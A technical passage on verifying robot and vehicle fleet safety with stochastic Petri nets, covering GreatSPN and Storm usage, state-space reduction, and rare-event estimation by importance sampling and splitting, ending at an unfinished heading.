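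GreatSPN checks the net's structure by looking for invariants, which it can compute from the arcs without listing any markings. A place invariant is a weighted sum of tokens that no transition can change. Here Working, Checking, Stopped and Hazard always hold three tokens in total, because every transition removes one token and adds one, so no place ever holds more than three. If the engineer forgot the arc from "repair" to Working, repaired robots would disappear from the model and GreatSPN would find no such invariant. A transition invariant is a set of firings that returns the net to the marking it started from. The net has one, consisting of "fail", "catch" and "repair". It doesn't include "miss", because nobody repairs a missed fault.

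Next, GreatSPN builds the reachability graph, which contains every marking the net can reach and the moves between them. This net has ten reachable markings: four safe markings, three hazard markings and three vanishing markings in which the monitor is checking a fault. The engineer can query the graph in CTL, a non-probabilistic logic whose formulas refer to all paths or to at least one path. The formula `AG ndeadlock` means that no reachable marking is a deadlock, in which no transition can fire. It is false here because the three hazard markings are deadlocks, as intended. In a model of a fleet that should run forever, the same result would point to a mistake.

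CTL takes every path into account, however unlikely. Amparore and colleagues show this with a net for a factory with three machines and a repairman. The CTL formula stating that the repairman always eventually returns from a job is false, because on some infinite paths no machine ever breaks down. Using a probabilistic check, they find that these paths have a total probability of zero.

The last step is to evaluate two expressions. `P{ #Hazard == 1 }` is the probability that Hazard holds a token at a given time. It should be 0.0024 at 8 hours and 0.0290 at 100 hours, as in the earlier calculations. `E{ #Working }` is the average number of working robots, and its long-run value is 2.94 in the version of the net where somebody repairs missed faults.

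For questions about the order and timing of events, the engineer draws a CSLTA automaton in the same editor. In the factory, one automaton starts its clock when a machine fails and stops it when the interrupted part is finished. The probability that the part is finished less than 5 time units after the failure is 30%, and for 50 time units it is 98.5%. A fleet operator could use the same automaton to measure how long a robot's breakdown delays a delivery.

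GreatSPN also accepts fixed delays and delays with other distributions, but its numerical solver computes only long-run results for such nets. It could calculate how often a robot's eight-hour battery runs out over a year, but not the probability that this happens during the first shift. Long-run results are enough for some fleets. Amparore describes a study of an Italian utility company whose technicians must reach at least 95% of suspected gas leaks within an hour. The model used travel times fitted to the company's records. With a call about every 30 minutes, the company needed four technicians.

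### The same net in Storm

GreatSPN saves its nets in project files with the ending .pnpro. Two commands, adapted from Storm's guide, convert such a file and compute the probability of a hazard within 100 hours:

```
storm-gspn --gspnfile robots.pnpro --to-jani robots.jani --addprops --capacity 3
storm --jani robots.jani --constants TIME_BOUND=100 --janiproperty MaxPrReachDeadlockTB
```

The first command translates the net into JANI, a text format for exchanging probabilistic models between tools. The option `--capacity 3` limits each place to three tokens, the bound already obtained from the place invariant. The option `--addprops` adds standard properties, including the maximum probability of reaching a deadlock within a time bound. The second command computes this probability. Since the hazard markings are the only deadlocks in the net, the result should again be 0.0290.

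This shortcut doesn't work for most nets, because the hazard and the deadlocks are different markings. For those nets, the engineer writes the formulas in a separate file and adds it to the first command with `--prop`, as in an example from the Quantitative Verification Benchmark Set, a public collection of probabilistic models. The same site lists programs that turn fault trees, planning problems and PRISM models into JANI, so the same model checker can check all of them.

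When Storm was first released in 2017, it could also build the Markov model directly from the net, but the guide describes only the route through JANI. According to Storm's *Releases*, Storm has not included the library that reads XML since version 1.6.0, and `storm-gspn` cannot open these net files unless the user installs that library separately.

Storm can also read nets in PNML, the ISO standard format for Petri nets, but Amparore points out that PNML has no proper way to record rates and weights. GreatSPN can therefore export only the structure of a net to PNML, and the three-robot net would lose its failure rate, its repair rate and the monitor's 99-to-1 odds. The project file keeps these values, and Storm can both read and write project files. Storm's *GSPN semantics for DFTs* gives a command that turns a dynamic fault tree into a net for the GreatSPN editor.

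An engineer who needs hundreds of variants of a net can build them in Python with stormpy, Storm's Python interface. Places have a capacity of 1 by default, so the script for the three-robot net needs to set a capacity of 3. Immediate transitions have a default weight of 0, so a script that omits the weights 99 and 1 leaves out the monitor's detection rate.

Rewards take an extra step, because they are not part of the net. For a model this small, the engineer can write the Markov chain by hand in PRISM's language, which Storm also reads:

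```
ctmc
module fleet
  w : [0..3] init 3;        // working robots
  h : bool init false;      // hazard
  [] !h & w>0 -> 0.0099*w : (w'=w-1);
  [] !h & w>0 -> 0.0001*w : (h'=true);
  [] !h & w<3 -> 0.5 : (w'=w+1);
endmodule
rewards "work"
  !h : w;
endrewards
```

The three lines that begin with square brackets describe a detected fault, a missed fault and a repair. The following command asks for the expected robot-hours before the first hazard, which the earlier equations put at 10,000:

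```
storm --prism robots.sm --prop 'R{"work"}=? [F h]'
```

Replacing the formula with `T=? [F h]` gives the expected time instead, 3,402 hours.

### Models, logics and rewards in the two tools

| | GreatSPN | Storm |
|---|---|---|
| Nets | GSPNs, coloured nets, nets with fixed delays | GSPNs |
| Models with choices | Markov decision Petri nets | Markov decision processes, Markov automata |
| Non-probabilistic logics | CTL, LTL, CTL* | – |
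| Probabilistic logics | CSLTA, which includes CSL | PCTL, CSL, LTL |
| Rewards | Average tokens and firing rates | Accumulated and long-run rewards |
| Several objectives at once | No | Yes |

Storm also handles models in which the controller cannot see the full state, and models with symbols in place of some probabilities. It is still under active development. Version 1.14.0, released in August, completed support for UMB, a binary model format that Storm had introduced in May (Storm, 2026). *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (Volk, Heck and colleagues, 2026) provides a hands-on tutorial.

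The tools differ most in how they handle rewards. *GreatSPN for MRgP solution and CSLTA model-checking* (Amparore and Donatelli, 2018) includes "Still very weak on reward" in a list of GreatSPN's features. This is probably still true. Amparore's 2021 overview describes measures built from token counts and firing rates, but neither it nor GreatSPN's repository page mentions reward formulas.

The token measures cover part of what the operator R does, because the average number of working robots at hour eight or in the long run is a reward. GreatSPN cannot directly compute the total reward before a hazard, but an engineer can work it out from two averages. If each hazard immediately returns the fleet to its initial marking, then on average the fleet has one hazard every 3,402 hours and 2.94 working robots, so it works 2.94 × 3,402 ≈ 10,000 robot-hours per hazard.

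The other option is to send the net to Storm, which Amparore's slides list among GreatSPN's external solvers. Schmidt and colleagues' paper on CASTeL describes Storm as a back end of both GreatSPN and PRISM, but it seems to be wrong about PRISM. Storm reads PRISM's language, but PRISM has its own solvers, and Storm's developers describe the two programs as competitors.

### Why the number of markings grows so fast

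Suppose N identical robots can each be in any of k places. A marking then corresponds to a row of N tokens and k − 1 dividers, where the tokens before the first divider are in the first place, and so on. There are C(N + k − 1, k − 1) such rows, which is the number of ways to choose which of the N + k − 1 positions hold dividers. If the robots have names, each can independently be in any of the k places, which gives k^N states.

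| Fleet | Identical robots | Named robots |
|---|---|---|
| 10 robots, 6 places | 3,003 | 60,466,176 |
| 100 robots, 6 places | 96,560,646 | about 6.5 × 10^77 |
| 10 robots, 30 places | 635,745,396 | about 5.9 × 10^14 |

The last row shows the first fleet with five battery levels. Splitting each of the six places into five, one for each level, increases the number of markings more than 200,000-fold. Ten battery levels would give about 340 billion markings. For identical robots, then, modelling each robot in more detail can increase the number of markings much more than adding robots does.

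The software stores one probability per marking and a table of all possible moves. At eight bytes each, the probabilities for 635,745,396 markings take 5 GB. If each marking has about ten moves and each move takes 16 bytes, the table takes another 100 GB. The calculation also takes longer as the fleet grows, because uniformisation needs more rounds when more robots are moving. For 100 robots that each make 20 moves an hour, the calculation needs about 16,000 rounds to cover an eight-hour shift.

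### Decision diagrams

A decision diagram stores a set of markings as paths through a graph with one level per place, and the branch taken at each level gives the number of tokens in that place. For ten robots in 30 places, paths that reach the same level with the same number of robots left to distribute can share a node. Each level after the first needs only 11 nodes, for zero to ten remaining robots. The whole diagram has 1 + 29 × 11 = 320 nodes and represents all 635,745,396 markings.

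Such savings require a regular model and a suitable order of levels. Suppose ten named robots each have a stop switch, and the control room keeps a copy of each switch's position. If each switch is next to its copy in the order, a diagram of the states in which all the copies are correct has 32 nodes. If all ten switches come before the copies, it has 3,071, because it needs a separate node at the first copy for each combination of switch positions. GreatSPN uses the place invariants, among other things, to look for a good order.

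The main drawback is that the probabilities rarely compress as well as the markings. Two markings can share part of a path, but their probabilities usually differ, and the software has to store both. An example in Storm's guide, run on an early version, has 254,304 states, which a diagram represents with 108 nodes. Storm built the model in less than a tenth of a second but needed 23 seconds to compute one expected reward. Amparore reports that GreatSPN's diagrams can encode more than 10^100 states, but no computer could store a separate probability for each one. The program that builds these diagrams can compute only long-run probabilities, and only by one basic method.

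### Symmetry and lumping

Lumping merges states that behave alike into blocks. It gives correct results if every state in a block has the same total rate of moving to each of the other blocks. The eight safe states of three identical robots meet this condition when the software merges them into four blocks.

If one robot is older and fails twice as often, the condition no longer holds. The two robots still running fail at a combined rate of 0.02 per hour when the old robot is stopped, but 0.03 when a newer one is stopped. The software can still treat the two newer robots as interchangeable, which leaves six safe states. In a real fleet, every difference in age or equipment reduces the saving in this way.

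Lumping is most useful if the software never has to build the full chain. Amparore and colleagues use a coloured version of their factory net with eight parts in groups of three, three and two. The parts within each group are interchangeable, so they can be swapped in 3! × 3! × 2! = 72 ways, and symmetry can shrink the model at most 72-fold. GreatSPN reduced 36.2 million tangible markings to 1.02 million, a factor of 36. The reduction was less than 72-fold because swapping two parts that are in the same place leaves the marking unchanged.

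GreatSPN can also merge more states than the symmetry allows and then split the blocks that break the chosen rule, which is either strong or exact lumping. Strong lumping uses the condition given above. Exact lumping uses a condition on the rates into the states of a block, and makes the states in a block equally likely.

| Method | States in the factory model, including vanishing markings |
|---|---|
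| None | 172 million |
| Symmetry | 4.6 million |
| Exact lumping | 4.3 million |
| Strong lumping | 154,172 |

Strong lumping produces by far the smallest model, but analysts can use it to answer only some questions about particular groups of parts. After exact lumping, the software can still recover each original state's probability by dividing the probability of its block by the number of states in that block.

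These savings did not extend to GreatSPN's model checkers, at least in 2016. An engineer had to convert a coloured net to an ordinary one before checking a CTL or CSLTA formula on it, and the conversion loses the symmetry. An engineer who plans to check such formulas on a fleet of identical robots is therefore better off modelling the robots as plain tokens from the start.

### Leaving out unlikely markings

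Most of the 96,560,646 markings of the 100-robot fleet are very unlikely, such as the one in which all the robots are waiting for repair. The software can skip the unlikely markings and replace them with a single absorbing state, "unexplored". The probability of reaching a hazard before "unexplored" is a lower bound on the true probability of reaching a hazard. Adding the probability of reaching "unexplored" gives an upper bound, since at worst every run that goes there ends in a hazard.

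In the three-robot example, if the software leaves out every marking with two or more robots stopped, it can only place the probability of a hazard within 100 hours between 2.8% and 13%. This range is too wide to show whether a 5% limit is met. If the software leaves out only the marking with all three stopped, the range is 2.9% to 3.1%.

Storm has an engine of this kind, which uses machine-learning methods to decide which states to explore. Partial exploration works well if the fleet spends nearly all its time in a small part of the state space, but badly for very rare accidents. To show that a collision has a probability below one in a billion, the software has to explore until the chance of leaving the explored part is also that low, and by then it may have built most of the model. Simulation doesn't need to store the state space, but it has its own difficulties with rare events.

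### Splitting the fleet into parts

If the robots don't affect each other, the engineer can analyse one robot and multiply. The introduction's calculation for ten robots did this, so it needed a chain with three states instead of 59,049.

Robots that share resources are not independent. Suppose a fleet has ten robots with the strict monitor, each of which leaves service at a rate of 0.06 per hour, and a single repair crew. A robot with its own crew would work for 16.7 hours on average and then spend two hours in repair, so it would be working 89% of the time. Treating the robots as independent predicts that 8.9 of the ten are working. The balance equations for the whole fleet give 7.2, because robots queue for the crew. The simplified model overestimates both the work done and the number of hazards by 24%. For three robots the error is only 2.5%, so a test on a small fleet would not have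 revealed the problem.

Other methods split the model but keep the interactions. One stores the table of moves as small tables combined by the Kronecker product. Ten named robots with six places each need ten tables of 36 entries, plus some more for each kind of interaction, such as a meeting at a charger. GreatSPN can send nets to an external solver, NSolve, that works this way. The small tables take little memory, but the software must still store 60,466,176 probabilities, which take about half a gigabyte.

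The engineer can also build a model of each part of the warehouse and shrink it by lumping before joining the parts. Lumping must not merge states that interact differently with other parts, which limits the savings if the parts interact often. A part can also have more states in isolation than in the full model. For example, a model of one aisle has to allow for any number of robots arriving, including numbers that would never arrive in the full model.

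GreatSPN's composition program joins nets by merging places or transitions with matching labels. This saves drawing, but the result has the same markings as one large net, so joining nets alone does not reduce the state space.

### Fluid approximation

For very large fleets, the software can replace the number of robots in each place with a continuous quantity that flows between places. If w robots are working and all c repair crews are busy, the number of working robots changes at the rate

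dw/dt = 0.5c − 0.06w

A computer can solve this equation just as quickly for a million robots as for ten. GreatSPN has a program called PN2ODE that solves nets this way. It can also add random noise to the equations.

In the long run, the equation gives w = 0.5c/0.06, or 8.33 working robots per crew. The table compares this value with the exact results for the same Markov model.

| Fleet | Average working, fluid | Average working, exact | Error |
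|---|---|---|---|
| 10 robots, 1 crew | 8.33 | 7.19 | 16% |
| 100 robots, 10 crews | 83.3 | 81.2 | 2.6% |

The fluid model assumes that the crews are always busy, but a small fleet sometimes has no stopped robots by chance. Its crew is then idle and cannot make up the lost time later. Such fluctuations matter less in a larger fleet because the random events largely average out.

The approximation suits questions about averages, such as how many crews a large warehouse needs. It is less suitable for safety. An engineer can still estimate the expected number of hazards by multiplying the average number of working robots by the rate of missed faults. But the fluid model cannot represent an accident between two particular robots at the same crossing, because it does not track individual robots.

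### Measured sizes and tool contests

Amparore puts the limit of GreatSPN's solver for nets with fixed delays at tens of millions of states. A scheduling model in the Quantitative Verification Benchmark Set shows how quickly a model can approach such limits. It has 117 states with 5 jobs and 2 servers, 16,439 with 10 jobs and 3 servers, and 1,896,568 with 15 jobs and 3 servers. Storm took 0.7 seconds to build the 16,439-state version and about 0.02 seconds to compute each of two expected values.

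The largest contest for Petri net tools doesn't test any probabilistic properties. The Model Checking Contest (2025) asked tools to count markings, find the largest number of tokens in a place, detect deadlocks, and check reachability, CTL and LTL formulas. It used 1,855 nets and gave each run 16 GB of memory and one hour. The state spaces can be very large, and the organisers' software displays any count above 10^4932 as infinite. These counts show how well decision diagrams and similar methods list markings, but not that any tool could compute the probability of a hazard in such a net.

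GreatSPN won the gold medal for state-space generation in 2018 and silver medals in the next four years. The 2025 results also list a version of GreatSPN second in that category, but this seems to be an error, because it isn't on that year's list of entrants.

Probabilistic model checkers have a separate contest, QComp, and Storm took part in 2019 and 2020, according to its *New version 1.11.0* (2025). In 2017, Storm's developers compared it with PRISM on 380 tasks from PRISM's own benchmark collection, giving each tool 30 minutes and 8 GB of memory per task. With the best settings for each task, Storm solved 361 and PRISM 346, and Storm was faster on the great majority. However, PRISM tended to be faster on large continuous-time Markov chains, which a stochastic Petri net of a fleet usually produces.

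## Estimating the probability of very rare accidents

Statistical model checking estimates a probability as the share of independent simulated runs that satisfy the formula. The number of runs needed depends on the probability and hardly at all on the size of the fleet. A few thousand runs are enough for frequent events, but serious accidents are so rare that estimating their probability takes an impractical number of runs.

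### Why one in a million takes 384 million runs

Let p be the probability of an accident in one run. Over n runs, the share of runs with an accident has mean p and standard deviation √(p(1 − p)/n), and a 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard deviations to either side. If the interval may extend no further than 10% of p, then

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n) = 0.1p, so n = 384 × (1 − p)/p

For p = 10⁻⁶, n is 384 million. However rare accidents are, the simulation has to produce about 384 of them, and four times as many to halve the width of the interval.

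| Event | Probability | Runs needed | Time at 1,000 runs per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard in one shift, three-robot example | 0.0024 | 160,000 | 3 minutes |
| One-in-a-million accident | 10⁻⁶ | 384 million | 4.4 days |
| Loss of control in a one-hour drive, Kölbl and Leue's first variant | 1.3 × 10⁻⁸ | 30 billion | 11 months |

A thousand runs per second is realistic for a small net. If each run also simulates a vehicle's physics and takes one second, 384 million runs take 12 years on one processor.

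The formula for the interval also assumes that the simulation has produced a fair number of accidents. In *A Taxonomy of Distance Metrics for Time-Sensitive Importance Splitting*, Dengler, Budde and Carnevali (2026) simulated two queues in series to find how often the second one overflows. It overflowed three times in 452 million plain runs, which gave an estimate of 6.6 × 10⁻⁹, plus or minus 7.5 × 10⁻⁹. The interval included negative values, which are impossible for a probability, and its upper end of 1.4 × 10⁻⁸ was below the estimate of about 1.7 × 10⁻⁸ from a much longer simulation. With so few events, an engineer should use an exact method based on the binomial or Poisson distribution.

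### When no accident has happened yet

If n runs produce no accident, the probability p of an accident in a run may still be above zero. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which n runs without an accident would have a probability of 5%, so (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. For small p, this gives p ≈ ln(20)/n, or about 3/n.

Bernardeschi, Fagiolini and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical model checking of a dynamic vehicle platoon*, used the tool Uppaal to simulate four cars driving in a close convoy for five minutes. On dry asphalt, with 15 metres between the cars, none of the 138 runs ended in a collision. Uppaal calculated a probability of at least 0.97 of avoiding a collision, and Bernardeschi and colleagues concluded that the safety properties held within the requested confidence interval. But the test could not rule out a 3% chance of a collision in five minutes, which would mean one collision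 every 2.8 hours on average. To show that the chance is below one in a million, they would have needed three million runs without a collision.

The same method worked well on ice, where collisions were common. With the engine's torque limited to 300 newton-metres, the convoy avoided a collision in only 459 of 1,271 runs, and most collisions involved the last two cars. With a limit of 100 newton-metres and a shorter gap of 10 metres, no collisions occurred in the simulated runs. Statistical model checking can therefore reveal a bad design quickly, though it takes far longer to show that a good one is safe enough.

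Bernardeschi and colleagues also describe an earlier study that combined Petri nets with statistical model checking for one self-driving car in a traffic jam. The study gave bounds on the probability of a collision and on the average distance driven before one. Ballarini and Barbot mention an application of Cosmos to autonomous vehicles, which is probably this study. Detailed vehicle physics makes each simulation run slower but doesn't change the number of runs needed to estimate the probability of a rare collision.

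### Miles on the road

In 2016 the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, applied the same arithmetic to road tests in its report *Driving to Safety*. Human drivers in the United States caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A driverless fleet would have to drive 3/(1.09 × 10⁻⁸), or about 275 million, miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. Estimating the fleet's death rate to within 20% would require observing about 96 deaths over 8.8 billion miles, which would take the same hundred cars 400 years.

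Commercial fleets have since become much larger. By September 2025, Waymo, which runs taxis in American cities, had published data on 127 million driverless miles. Over that distance, a fleet exactly as dangerous as the average human driver would have a 25% chance of causing no deaths. If one death occurs, the distance needed to support the same claim rises to 435 million miles.

Injuries are more frequent than deaths, so researchers can compare a fleet's injury rate with that of human drivers much sooner. Waymo reported about 90% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers have over the same distance. This is good evidence about injuries, but the reduction in deaths could be different, since fatal crashes may have other causes. The arithmetic also treats all miles as equivalent, although a real fleet receives new software and moves into new cities.

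### Small probabilities in exact calculations

Numerical model checking doesn't count accidents, so a rarer accident needs no extra runs. Suppose the monitor in the three-robot example misses one fault in a million instead of one in a hundred. Uniformisation still takes about 90 rounds to cover 100 hours, and the probability of a hazard falls from 0.029 to about 2.9 × 10⁻⁶. The difficulty is precision. Stopping after 90 rounds guaranteed an error of less than one in a million, which was negligible before but is now a third of the result. (The actual error is far smaller in this example, but the guarantee doesn't show it.)

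With an absolute tolerance of 10⁻⁶, a solver may return any number within 10⁻⁶ of the true value. If the true probability is 10⁻⁸, it may return 0, or 9 × 10⁻⁷, which is 90 times the true value. The engineer therefore can't tell from the result whether the accident has a probability of 10⁻⁸ or ten times that, and needs a relative tolerance, such as 1% of the result.

Subtraction causes a similar loss of accuracy. If a tool computes the probability of a safe journey as 0.999999 with an error of 10⁻⁶, subtracting it from 1 gives an accident probability between 0 and 2 × 10⁻⁶. It is safer to compute the accident probability directly.

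Very fast events are a bigger problem for uniformisation than very rare ones. If a car's controller reacts within a millisecond, analysing one hour of driving takes at least 3.6 million rounds, no matter how rarely the hardware fails.

Properties without a time bound have a different problem, because the solver has to decide when to stop. Suppose an underwater robot is on a long mission. Each second it completes the mission with probability 5 × 10⁻⁷, is lost with the same probability, and otherwise carries on. By symmetry, the probability x that it is ever lost is 1/2. Value iteration starts with x = 0 and repeatedly computes

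x = 5 × 10⁻⁷ + 0.999999x

The first round changes x by 5 × 10⁻⁷. A solver that stops once the change is below 10⁻⁶ would stop here and return a probability a million times too low. A relative test, which divides the change by the current value of x, is better but still stops too early, after about 690,000 rounds, with x = 0.25. Both tests measure how fast the result is changing, and a result that changes slowly can still be far from correct. Solving this one equation directly avoids the problem, but in a large model a slow loop may run through thousands of states.

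Interval iteration, a form of sound iteration, adds a second calculation that starts from 1 and approaches the true value from above. After 690,000 rounds the two results are 0.25 and 0.75, so the engineer can see that the answer is still imprecise. After 6.9 million rounds they are 0.4995 and 0.5005. For rare accidents, the solver should continue until the gap is small compared with the lower value. The solver must first deal with any parts of the model where a run could stay forever, because otherwise the upper value might remain at 1. In Storm, the option `--sound` selects methods with this kind of guarantee, and `--exact` calculates with fractions, which removes rounding errors but takes longer.

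When the model fits in memory, exact calculation is usually the better choice, even for very rare events. In *Path-ZVA*, Reijsbergen, de Boer and colleagues (2018) compared it with an improved form of simulation on a model of a database with processors, controllers and disks. With separate repair crews for each type of part, the model had 421,875 states, and PRISM typically found the probability of a system failure within a second. If one crew repairs parts in the order they fail, the model has to record that order, and the number of states rises to 2.1 billion. PRISM could not solve this version. The improved simulation estimated a probability of 1.07 × 10⁻⁵ to within 2.5% from 7,483 runs, after about 39 seconds of preparation. Plain simulation would have needed about 577 million runs for the same precision.

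### Importance sampling

Importance sampling makes the accident more likely in the simulation and corrects for the change. Each time the software uses an altered probability, it multiplies the run's weight by the original probability divided by the altered one. The run's final weight is called its likelihood ratio. The estimate is the sum of the weights of the runs that end in an accident, divided by the total number of runs.

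With the monitor that misses one fault in a million, the three-robot fleet reaches a hazard in an eight-hour shift with probability 2.4 × 10⁻⁷. Plain simulation would need about 1.6 billion shifts to estimate this to within 10%. If the simulated monitor instead misses half of all faults, each missed fault multiplies the shift's weight by 10⁻⁶/0.5, or 0.000002, and each detected fault multiplies it by about 2. About one shift in nine then ends in a hazard, typically with a weight of 0.000002. The estimate reaches the same precision after about 3,200 shifts, 500,000 times fewer than plain simulation needs.

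The altered model must leave every route to the accident possible, so more bias isn't always better. If the simulated monitor missed every fault, for example, no run could contain a detected fault followed by a missed one. Such runs make up about a tenth of the accident's true probability, so the estimate would be about 10% too low, however many shifts the engineer simulated.

In theory, the perfect choice would be to multiply the probability of each move by the chance of an accident from the state it leads to, then rescale the results so that they add up to 1. Every run would then end in an accident with the same weight, and a single run would give the exact answer. But this requires already knowing the answer, so Path-ZVA uses an approximation based on the most likely routes to the failure, which it finds by searching a small part of the state space. In one test, a system with four components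 of each of two types failed when all four of either type were down. The probability that this happened before everything was working again was one in a million. Path-ZVA estimated it to within 0.03% from 10,000 runs, while plain simulation produced no failures in the same number of runs.

In three tests on larger fault-tolerant computer systems, one version of Path-ZVA was between about 900 and 3,600 times as efficient as plain simulation, counting preparation time. A simpler method, which gives failures a combined chance of one half whenever a repair is also possible, was less efficient than plain simulation in all three tests. Its runs contained so many failures and repairs that it completed only 27,000 in two minutes, while plain simulation completed 32 million.

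A badly chosen bias can produce an estimate whose margin of error excludes the true value. Reijsbergen and colleagues tried the simpler method on a system whose crew repairs parts of one type only after two have failed. While one such part is broken, a part of the other type may fail and return to service dozens of times before its only spare fails too. These long runs account for about half of the true probability, but the altered model rarely produces them. The true value was 1.96 × 10⁻⁷, and the method returned 1.14 × 10⁻⁷, plus or minus 7%. In a variant of the system, it returned 4.1 × 10⁻¹⁰, plus or minus 58%, when the true value was 5 × 10⁻⁶, about 12,000 times higher. The margin of error is calculated from the runs that occurred, so it can be small because the most important runs are missing.

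Barbot, Haddad and Picaronny avoid such false intervals in *Coupling and Importance Sampling for Statistical Model Checking* by using a smaller model that software can solve exactly. Let h(s) be the accident probability that the smaller model gives for state s. The simulation multiplies the probability of each move from s to s′ by h(s′)/h(s), and assigns any leftover probability to ending the run without an accident. Along a run that ends in an accident, all the ratios cancel except the first value of h, so every accident has the same weight. If h is 10⁻⁵ at the start and one run in ten ends in an accident, the estimate is 10⁻⁶. Since each run either ends in an accident or doesn't, an exact binomial interval applies, and about 3,500 runs give a precision of 10%.

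This works only if the average of h over possible next states never exceeds h in the current state. Barbot and colleagues prove that this condition holds by coupling the large and small models, which means following them side by side with linked random events. Finding a suitable small model still takes thought. *Importance Sampling for Model Checking of Continuous Time Markov Chains* extends the method to continuous time through uniformisation.

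For stochastic Petri nets, software can find a good bias from the net itself. *Automated rare event simulation for stochastic Petri nets* (Reijsbergen, De Boer and colleagues, 2013) presents a way to do this without generating the full state space. Earlier methods relied on human insight, rules of thumb or an analysis of every state. The automated method suits fleets that are safe because their parts rarely fail. It is less effective for fleets that depend on many spares, because the search for likely routes to an accident then has to cover much more of the model.

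### Importance splitting

Importance splitting saves simulation runs that come closer to the accident and continues each from there several times, without changing the model's probabilities. *Importance Splitting for Statistical Model Checking Rare Properties* describes the accident's probability as a product of much larger conditional probabilities.

Suppose a collision in a warehouse takes three steps. A robot's brake develops an undetected fault, the robot then meets a person in an aisle, and the person fails to step aside. Each step has a probability of 1/100 once the previous one has happened, so the probability of a collision is 10⁻⁶. The software first simulates 114,000 shifts, and the brake develops an undetected fault in about 1,140 of them. It saves the states of those runs and starts 114,000 new runs from them. The robot meets a person in about 1,140 of the new runs, and the software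 starts a third set of 114,000 runs from those. If the shares of runs that reach the next step are 0.0101, 0.0098 and 0.0102, the estimated probability of a collision is their product, 1.01 × 10⁻⁶.

With n runs per stage, each share has a relative variance of 99/n, and the product of the three has about 297/n. A precision of 10% therefore requires n = 384 × 297, or about 114,000. That makes about 342,000 partial runs in total, instead of 384 million full ones. This calculation assumes that all the runs saved at a stage have the same chance of going further. If the collision happens mostly with heavily loaded robots, the estimate depends mainly on the few saved runs with heavy loads and is less precise.

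Splitting has been used with Petri nets since at least 1996, when Kelling's *A Framework for Rare Event Simulation of Stochastic Petri Nets Using "RESTART"* applied a version that copies a run when it reaches a new level. Each accident then counts as a fraction of one, to correct for the copies. The main difficulty is choosing the importance function, which scores how close each state is to the accident. *Rare Event Simulation for non-Markovian repairable Fault Trees* (2019) builds this function automatically by combining scores for the parts of a fault tree. If the levels are too far apart, most runs die out between them, and if they are too close together, the software spends most of its time on copies.

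Splitting can't help if the accident happens in a single jump. The monitor that misses one fault in a million is an example, because there is no state between a fault and a missed fault. Importance sampling easily handles this by changing one probability. But it is much harder to apply to nets with non-exponential delays, and researchers generally prefer splitting for those.

*Time-Sensitive Importance Splitting* (Dengler, Budde and colleagues, 2025) addresses a difficulty that such delays cause for ordinary splitting. In its example, a system fails if the mains supply goes down while the backup battery is being repaired. The backup lasts between 9.8 and 12 time units and takes at most 0.1 to repair, and the mains lasts between 18 and 20. In the shortest route to failure, the backup breaks down early twice and the mains fails late, during the second repair. If the simulator draws lifetimes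 of 9.9 for the backup and 19.9 for the mains, the system could fail after four more events. With lifetimes of 11.5 and 19.0, it would need at least fourteen. Ordinary splitting gives both runs the same score because everything is working in both.

The remedy is to search backwards from the failure for the ranges of remaining times that can lead to it, and to include these ranges in the score. The 2026 paper also lets the simulator redraw each part's remaining lifetime, given how long the part has already lasted, so that a run doesn't depend on one lucky draw at the start. It also lets the simulator abandon runs that no longer have time to reach the failure before the deadline. The table shows the half-width of the 95% interval, as a percentage of the probability, after 20 minutes of computing.

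| Model | Probability | Plain simulation | Splitting without timers | Splitting with timers and both improvements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small fault tree | 5.2 × 10⁻⁷ | 27% | 31% | 0.6% |
| Larger fault tree | 2.2 × 10⁻⁸ | No failures seen | 220% | 6% |
| Two queues | 1.7 × 10⁻⁸ | 44% | 36% | 1.8% |

Splitting without timers was hardly better than plain simulation, and on the small fault tree it was slightly worse. The improved method was about 2,000 times as efficient as plain simulation on that tree. Dengler and colleagues prove that if every delay can be arbitrarily short or long, as exponential delays can, the timers add nothing to the score once the simulator redraws them. The improved method therefore helps with fleets that have fixed time limits, such as eight-hour batteries or set maintenance intervals, but not with an ordinary GSPN.

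For the larger fault tree, the improved method in the table gave a probability between 3.1 and 3.3 × 10⁻⁸, while the same method without redrawing gave one between 2.6 and 2.8 × 10⁻⁸. These intervals don't overlap, so at least one of them is almost certainly wrong. The reference value of 2.2 × 10⁻⁸ is too imprecise to show which, because it comes from 12 hours of plain simulation, which at the published speed would have produced only about 14 failures. An engineer who relies on splitting or importance sampling should therefore repeat the estimate with a different score or bias, and test the method on a smaller fleet that exact calculation can handle.

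### Predicting reachability with machine learning

Another idea is to train a model to predict which markings a net can reach, or how likely it is to reach them, instead of exploring or simulating the net each time. Schmidt and colleagues suggest this as a future direction for CASTeL and cite a 2023 method for unbounded Petri nets by Qi and colleagues. They expect it to make simulation and model checking fast but less accurate on rare events. This trade-off is worthwhile for some purposes. For example, an operator comparing average delivery times under thousands of layouts may not care about very rare markings.

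A learned predictor is poorly suited to safety checks because hazard markings are usually rare. It needs examples of accidents to learn from, but if an accident has a probability of 10⁻⁶, a million simulated runs have a 37% chance of containing none. Training also typically rewards average accuracy over all the examples, so it does little to improve a predictor that always answers "no accident" and is right 999,999 times in a million. False alarms are just as damaging. If the predictor recognises every real accident but also raises a false alarm on one safe run in 10,000, it puts the probability at about 10⁻⁴, a hundred times too high. Applying it to more runs doesn't help, since it keeps making the same mistakes.

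Using the predictor to choose which markings to leave out of the model would be its most dangerous use. If it wrongly classified a hazard marking as unreachable, an otherwise exact calculation could return a probability of zero. Partial exploration avoids this error because its upper bound accounts for the markings it leaves out.

A learned predictor is much safer as a guide for simulation. It can supply the score for importance splitting or the bias for importance sampling, while the simulation still follows the rules of the net and corrects for any change in the probabilities. Over enough runs, a poor prediction increases computing time but doesn't shift the average of the estimates, as long as every route to the accident stays possible. With too few runs, a poor prediction can produce the narrow but wrong confidence intervals that Reijsbergen and colleagues found with a hand-made bias.

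## Whether the model matches the vehicle

Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025), in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, state that a guarantee proved for a model carries over to the real machine if the assumptions connecting the two are true. They collected 423 such assumptions from 104 papers on software-controlled machines. The papers were often vague about sensing and perception, and seldom stated what they assumed about neural networks.

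A safety claim based on a stochastic Petri net of a fleet needs five assumptions:

- The markings include every situation that matters for safety.
- The delays have the assumed distributions.
- The rates and probabilities are correct.
- Failures depend on each other in the way the net describes.
- The vehicles and their surroundings stay as they were when the engineer measured them.

### Situations missing from the model

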